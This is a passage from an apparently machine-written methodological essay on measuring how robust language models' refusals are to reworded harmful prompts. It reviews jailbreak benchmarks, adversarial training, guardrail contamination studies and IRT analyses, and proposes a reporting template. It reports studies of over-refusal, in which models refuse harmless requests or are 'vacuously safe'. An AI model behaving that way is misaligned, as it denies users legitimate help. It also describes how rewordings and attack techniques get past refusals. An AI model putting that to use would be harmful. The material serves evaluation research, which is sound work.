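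This pair supports only tentative conclusions. The gap in attack success rate is about seven questions out of 330, which could easily be chance. Vicuna 13B also wrote the rewordings for every model, including itself, and a model may respond differently to rewordings in its own style. The stability value for 10% should be zero for any model that already fails on at least 10% of the questions in their original wording, so a comparison at that level also needs the failure rates on the unedited questions.

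Mistral 7B did very well on the Alpaca questions but much worse on the forbidden ones. Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two kinds of stability and suggest that a model that understands subtle meaning better may be easier to manipulate through role-play. One model's results are weak evidence for a general trade-off. The forbidden set also includes areas such as legal advice and political lobbying, where a model is not always wrong to give a helpful answer.

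The Llama 2 models were in the Alpaca test but not the other one, because it was extremely hard to produce failures in them with the search. Finding no failures within the search budget is still a result, and leaving out such models removes the most stable ones from the ranking.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published the same measurement for newer ones. Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar (2025) address a related question in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They test whether a given perturbation changes a model's responses, and report a p-value and an effect size. Their test could help an evaluator separate a real change in the responses from random variation, but it doesn't find the smallest perturbation that causes a failure.

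### A similarity where a distance should be

A more basic problem with the cost that Liu and colleagues print is that it is multiplied by cosine similarity, which is highest when two texts are the same. Identical prompts therefore get a higher cost than dissimilar ones. The table uses invented similarities to compare the printed cost with a corrected one that uses 1 minus the similarity.

| Changed prompt | Similarity | Length ratio | Cost as printed | Corrected cost |
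|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Light rewording | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Heavy rewording | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Heavy rewording, twice as long | 0.70 | 2 | 1.40 | 0.60 |

The formula as printed gives the heavy rewording of equal length the lowest value of the four, lower even than leaving the prompt unchanged. With θ₁ set to 2, it would give 2.0 for a mix in which nobody changed a word and 1.4 for one in which everybody used the heavy rewording. A model that had already reached the chosen failure rate would get a positive stability value instead of zero.

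The formula may be a mistake in the write-up. Liu and colleagues say that their cost penalises changes in meaning, which fits the corrected version. But the same product also appears in their dual formula and in the proof, where they call it a distance function, so it isn't a single misprint. The paper doesn't link to code that would show which formula produced the curves. If the experiments used the printed one, the rankings mostly reflect how much longer the successful prompts were, with a bonus for straying from the original meaning. The attack success rates aren't affected either way because they don't depend on the cost.

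Length still barely affects the corrected score when the similarity is high, because the formula multiplies the two parts. A prompt twice as long as the original, with a similarity of 0.99, would have a corrected score of only 0.02. Any errors in how the embedding model represents meaning also affect the score. A count of edited words is cruder, but its errors are easier to see.

### Errors in the failure distances

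A limited set of candidates makes the measured stability value too high. If the nearest failing prompt isn't among the K candidates, the formula uses a more distant one or treats the request as one that never fails. Suppose a search on model A misses two of the three one-word failures and finds failures for those requests only at three words. The five smallest distances are then 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the stability value for 50% is 0.8 instead of 0.5. This error is especially likely when the search is designed to find failures quickly but not to keep them close to the original prompt.

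False failures lower the measured value. In the earlier example of a judge with a 1% false-positive rate, 25 variants at one distance gave each request a 22% chance of a false failure. With 25 one-word variants for each of model B's nine refused requests, about two would have a false failure at a distance of 1. If the model always refuses those two requests, the five smallest distances would be 0, 1, 1, 4 and 5, and the stability value would drop from 2.1 to 1.1. The measured value is therefore an upper bound only if someone has checked the failures it is based on. These are the failures at the smallest distances, so the checker can start there and stop once enough requests have a confirmed failure to reach the chosen rate.

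Certified radii provide a lower bound. If no refused request can fail at a distance below m, every additional failure costs at least m, so

worst failure rate ≤ current failure rate + budget / m.

For example, suppose a detector like those Chen and colleagues certified is guaranteed to flag every version of the refused requests within two token substitutions, so a failure requires at least three. Raising the failure rate from 10% to 50% would then require an average of at least 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 substitutions per request. Like the certificates, this bound covers only substitutions.

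Le and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for neural networks with continuous inputs:

worst average loss ≤ current average loss + L × budget,

where L limits how steeply the loss can rise per unit of distance. It takes the place of 1/m. They also give a simple example in which the true increase is only half of what this kind of bound allows. For Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, their limit on L can grow as fast as n^(H/2), where n is the length of the input and H is the number of layers. In a model with 32 layers, doubling the length could multiply the limit by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. A bound that loose says almost nothing about refusals.

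### Training against the worst mix

Several recent papers use robust risk to train models, and their formulas look much like the ones above. The difference is in what the calculation is free to change:

- Measurement: max over mixes near the reference { failure rate of a fixed model }
- Training: min over model weights { max over mixes near the reference { training loss } }

Measurement finds the worst mix for a fixed model, while training repeatedly adjusts the model to do better on whichever mix is currently worst.

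Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, start from a method that perturbs the embeddings of harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse anyway. They give more weight in training to the perturbed examples on which the model does worst, with a KL limit on how far the weights can shift. One version, tested on 40 HarmBench requests, cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% for Mistral 7B and from 22.6% to 12.1% for Zephyr 7B.

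Some models refuse a request but answer it when a user translates it or puts it in the past tense, because such wordings were missing from the training set. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) address this in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* by using a diffusion language model to write prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful response. They generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keep the 16 that work best and train on those, again with perturbed embeddings.

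They also prove that if the absolute value of the loss never exceeds M, the risk on the generated prompts differs from the risk on real ones by at most 2Mε. ε is the average gap between the two distributions, where the gap is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. But nobody can check ε directly, because the real distribution of prompts is unknown.

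Neither method produces a stability value as a by-product, for three reasons. First, the training loss compares the probabilities of a harmful response and a refusal, which is not a failure rate. Second, a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no actual text, so its distance from the original prompt can't be counted in edited words. Third, Hu and colleagues set the radius of their perturbations to infinity, limiting them only by the number of search steps, and they treat prompts as triggers for harmful responses without requiring a prompt's meaning to stay the same. That is reasonable for training, where any harmful response is worth preventing, but the failure distance is measured only over admissible prompts.

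An evaluator can still measure the stability value before and after such training, using requests and rewordings left out of the training. The evaluation should include harmless requests, because refusing everything can also raise a model's stability value. One of the Llama 3 8B models that Zhang and colleagues trained had an attack success rate of 0%, but its score on 40 simple harmless queries fell to 65%.

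## Comparing the result with a fixed benchmark score

A fixed benchmark needs no search, distance or proof, so it takes far less work than the measurements described so far. If its prompts are a random sample of the requests a model will receive, the refusal rate estimates how often the model will refuse such requests in their usual wordings. With 400 prompts and a refusal rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Most benchmarks aren't random samples, however. Someone wrote or chose the prompts, so the rate may not hold for other requests.

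The refusal rate on plainly worded requests is only the starting point of the robustness curve. It doesn't measure how the model responds to nearby wordings, such as those GPT-4.1 failed to refuse in Heverin's tests.

### When a fixed set is enough

Fixed sets of prompts work well for regression testing, which means rerunning the same test after each change to a model to check that nothing has got worse. The old and new versions receive the same prompts, so an evaluator can compare their responses prompt by prompt.

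Suppose the old version refuses 360 of 400 prompts and the new version refuses 352. If the new version stopped refusing ten prompts and started refusing two others, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If it stopped refusing 40 and started refusing 32, the two versions' refusal rates would be the same as in the first case, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about 41% of the time. So many changes in both directions would also suggest that responses vary from run to run. Running the old version twice would show how many results change when the model stays the same.

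A fixed set of prompts is also enough to compare models on those prompts, if the judge and sampling settings are the same. The comparison may not hold when the prompts are reworded, since the ranking of models in Liu and colleagues' tests changed with the chosen failure rate.

Fixed tests can be very short. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected responses from up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found three main traits in the full set, and three fixed tests of 25 prompts each gave good estimates of those traits. A post about the paper suggests running such tests at many points during training and after small changes, such as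 a new system prompt. Seventy-five prompts can detect a general change in behaviour, but they could easily miss a new failure on one kind of request.

Some benchmarks are now too easy to be used for ranking good models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three of its four sets of harmful prompts, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. These sets are still useful for regression testing, because a model that drops from 99% to 90% has clearly changed.

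### Training on the test prompts

Developers can train a model on public benchmark prompts, deliberately or because the prompts are in the text they collect. In the extreme case, a model learns to refuse only the exact wordings in the test. Its refusal rate on the benchmark is then 100%, although changing one word in any of the requests makes it comply.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this problem in ten guardrail classifiers. The study compared their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections with their accuracy on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%. The study did not test chat models' own refusals.

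Accuracy here counts both harmless prompts allowed and harmful prompts blocked, and the two sets contain very different proportions of each. By the paper's totals, 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that allowed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even if it had never seen any of the prompts before.

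The published figures are detailed enough to work out approximate results for the harmful prompts alone. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts:

| Guardrail | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
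| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The first two guardrails did much worse on new harmful prompts. The other two did about equally well on both sets, so LlamaGuard's reported drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different share of harmless prompts.

Even the large drops don't prove that the guardrails had trained on the public prompts. Many of the new prompts present a request as business or research, which may make them harder for any classifier. Some may not deserve blocking. One example in the paper asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guardrail may well be right to allow it. Young acknowledges that the gap could reflect a change in prompt style instead of memorisation.

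In a cleaner test, the evaluator would reword each public prompt, check that the new version is admissible and compare the two results. The request would then be the same in both versions, and the evaluator could record how far the new wording is from the original.

### Learning surface cues

A classifier can also score well by recognising where a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from the internal activations of four open models. This again tests classifiers, not refusals. The data came from 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts, and Fomin merged two of the collections for the main test. Of the resulting 17, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. One of the harmless collections consisted of Enron emails, so a classifier could label all of it correctly just by recognising the email format.

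Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Every collection is likely to appear in both training and testing, so cues about which collection a prompt came from still help the classifier. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the classifier on all but one collection, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each collection.

The results are in AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

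| Model supplying the activations | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the overstatement as 8.0 to 16.5 points, where one point is 0.01 of AUC. But the printed values for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points.

Part of the drop could come from combining scores across held-out collections, because a different classifier scores each one and their scales may differ slightly. But accuracy also fell within single collections. On one that was half malicious and half harmless, accuracy was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it had not.

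Results also varied greatly between similar collections of harmful prompts. With Llama's activations, the classifier caught 90.8% of the AdvBench prompts when AdvBench was held out, but only 42.8% of the HarmBench prompts when HarmBench was. A good result on one collection is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will do well on another.

The collections were easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified which collection a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. However, when Fomin removed 14 features that depended heavily on particular collections, AUC changed by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Fomin also notes that the test doesn't measure robustness against someone who adapts their prompts to the classifier.

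### Separating the model from the prompts

A refusal rate depends on both the prompts and the model, so 80% on a hard set may be a better result than 90% on an easy one. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to separate these two effects. The study tests responses from chat models, so its results concern refusals, although its title refers to guardrails.

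They put 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. A configuration is one model with one set of sampling settings. Ten responses to each prompt made about 1.9 million in total. The chance of a safe response is

σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the model's general robustness, and δ adjusts it for the language.
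- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all prompts.
- τ is any further difficulty of this prompt in this language.
- α determines how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones.

Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 1. In English, where the other three terms are zero, the chance of a safe response is σ(1), or 73%. In a language with γ = 0.4 and τ = 0.6, it falls to σ(0), or 50%, although the model's robustness hasn't changed.

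The study found that 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations. Earlier work had led researchers to expect more failures in languages with little training data.

Some of the prompts were also faulty. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, and one of the 315 is a request for ways to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. In one translation, a request about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming a car. A benchmark that expects refusals of such prompts penalises models for answering them. Reference answers can be wrong too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a nonsensical question about brown rice speaking English, and the supposedly better answer invents a slang meaning.

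Separating the sources of difficulty improved some predictions but not all. When Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the results, their method predicted them with an AUC of 0.939, compared with 0.894 for the best simple alternative. When they hid the results for a whole family of models, their method's AUC was 0.834, lower than the 0.863 they got by looking up how often other models had failed on the same prompt in the same language.

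The robustness score θ is not a failure distance, because two wordings can be equally difficult whether they differ by one word or by fifty. But an evaluator could apply the same method to a set of rewordings and plot each one's difficulty against its distance from the original. The plot would show whether prompts generally get harder to refuse as the wording moves further from the original, which can't be learned from the distance to the nearest failure alone.

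Findings differ on whether one score is enough. Zhang and colleagues found that a single trait explained most of the differences in refusal across types of harm. On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found that three traits predicted held-out results better than one. These traits covered direct requests, requests set inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. The studies used different prompts and models, so both findings may be correct. For a mixed test set, separate robustness curves for groups like these are safer than one overall curve.

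### Ordinary and attacked scores

AILuminate is a series of safety benchmarks from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and research institutions. Its jailbreak benchmark gives a system ordinary harmful prompts, rewrites them with known techniques for getting past refusals, and compares the responses. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 unnamed systems received a lower grade on the rewritten prompts, 29 of them by one grade and six by two.

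The latest version is from October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems on 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, and report results for 11 attack techniques. The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to ordinary prompts − share of safe responses to attacked prompts.

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on ordinary prompts to 18.65% on attacked ones, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap varied widely between systems. The three with 31 billion parameters or fewer had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall figure is an unweighted average, the other five must average slightly below zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses to attacked prompts than to ordinary ones.

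A negative gap could mean that a system is robust, but Maple and colleagues list other possible explanations. The system may not have understood the rewritten prompts, or it may refuse anything that looks like an attack, whatever the request. The judge may also have made mistakes.

They found that their automated judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. If these errors are more common for attacked prompts, they can create a gap by themselves. For example, a system that never fails would appear to have a 7-point gap if the judge wrongly flagged 5% of its responses to ordinary prompts and 12% of those to attacked prompts.

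The resilience gap is more informative than an ordinary safety score, but it doesn't measure how much the prompts changed. A gap of 20 points could come from small edits or from complete rewrites. A system that helps with every harmful request has a gap of 0, as does a system that refuses them all. The gap also averages over attacks. If every request received the same number of attacks, at least 18.65% of requests had at least one failure, averaged across the systems. The share could be much higher if different attacks succeeded on different requests.

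MLCommons withholds the attacked prompts so that developers can't train on them and attackers can't reuse them, but approved auditors can inspect them. The same arrangement would work for failure distances, because an evaluator can publish the number of edited words without publishing the words.

Developers report their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. The post about *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as an example, which includes scores for refusals and for safety in agentic tasks. A reader can't convert a refusal score into a failure distance without knowing the original request behind each prompt and how far the wording had moved from it.

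Some independent tests measure the effort needed to cause a failure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get past the safeguards of four leading models. That cost measures search effort, so it is useful alongside a failure distance but can't replace one.

### Refusing harmless requests

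A program that refuses every message has a perfect refusal rate and an infinite failure distance for every request. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". To detect this kind of safety, an evaluator has to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

XSTest is a public test set that contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones with alarming wording. The harmful prompts are one of the three sets that are now too easy for most models on HELM Safety, but the harmless prompts are still needed to show whether a model reached its high refusal rate by refusing too readily.

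Results from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that this problem is common. They compared 134 models on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did better on the harmful sets tended to do worse on the harmless one, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Averaging the three scores would partly cancel out these differences. Results on AdvBench didn't show the same trade-off, so refusing more harmful requests doesn't always mean refusing more harmless ones.

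To measure a failure distance, the evaluator should use harmless prompts that match the harmful ones as closely as possible. "How do I move into my neighbour's house?" is a good match for the burglary question because only one word differs. The evaluator should then alter both prompts in the same ways. Otherwise, a model that refuses every misspelled or translated prompt will look robust, because the evaluator won't see that it refuses harmless ones too.

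In an invented example, three models receive 100 harmful requests and 100 matched harmless ones:

| Model | Harmful requests with no failure found | Harmless requests refused, original wording | Harmless requests refused, same rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60% | 3% | 4% |
| G | 85% | 3% | 48% |
| H | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Model G looks much better than model F until the last column, which shows that model G refuses nearly half of the harmless requests once someone rewords them. A test with only the original wordings would show that model H refuses too many harmless requests, but it would not reveal the same problem in model G.

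The last column is an average over rewordings, whereas the first counts a request as failed if the model complies with even one rewording. This difference is reasonable for most purposes because one failed refusal can give a user harmful help, while a user who is wrongly refused can usually try another wording. An evaluator who wants to treat both errors alike can measure the smallest change that makes the model refuse a harmless request.

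### A reporting template

A report of a failure distance should let another evaluator repeat the measurement and see how much the result depends on the search. The table lists what the report should contain, with Young's guardrail study as an example. For a guardrail, a failure means allowing a harmful prompt.

| Item | What to report | Young's study |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The unit and the counting rule | **Missing** |
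| Admissibility test | Who or what compared each changed prompt with the original, and how often they were wrong | **Partly missing.** Annotators labelled the new prompts, but there were no originals to compare |
| Judge | The method, the definition of failure and the error rates | **Partly missing.** Rules extracted each guardrail's verdict, with only a limited check for errors |
| Search budget | The search method, prompts per distance and responses per prompt | 1,445 fixed prompts, one response each, no adaptive search |
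| Upper bound | The share of requests with no confirmed failure within each radius | **Missing** |
| Lower bound | The share of requests with a certified radius of at least each value, and the edits the proof covers | **Missing** |
| Confidence intervals | The uncertainty from the sample of requests | Given for overall accuracy, with a margin of 8.2 points for the new prompts |
| No failure found | The number of such requests and the budget spent on them | **Missing** |
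| Harmless refusals | The rate for matched prompts, before and after rewording | **Partly missing.** Error rates of 0.6% to 35.9% on harmless prompts, but no matched pairs |

Young set out to compare accuracy on familiar and new prompts, so most of these gaps are not faults in the study. Filling them would require a plainly worded original for each new prompt, several admissible rewordings at each distance, and a matched harmless prompt changed in the same ways. The source table also needs a correction, because its rows add up to 610 harmless prompts but the listed total is 510.

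A completed summary can be short. Here is an invented one for a chat model tested on 200 requests, with distance in edited words:

- **Original wording:** the model refused 184 requests (92%).
- **Search:** up to 500 admissible rewordings per request, with five responses to each. One failed refusal in five counted as a failure, and a person confirmed every failure used to set a distance.
- **Within five words:** the search found failures for 46 more requests, leaving 138 (69%, with a margin of 6 points).
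- **Certified radius:** none, so the lower bound on the robustness curve is 0%.
- **No failure at any distance:** 90 requests (45%).
- **Matched harmless requests:** the model refused 4% in their original wording and 11% of the rewordings.

For these 200 requests, the true share that the model refuses under every rewording within five words is between 0% and 69%. The 6-point margin accounts only for the choice of requests, not for failures that the search missed, so reporting the model's robustness as "69%, plus or minus 6" would make the result look far more certain than it is.
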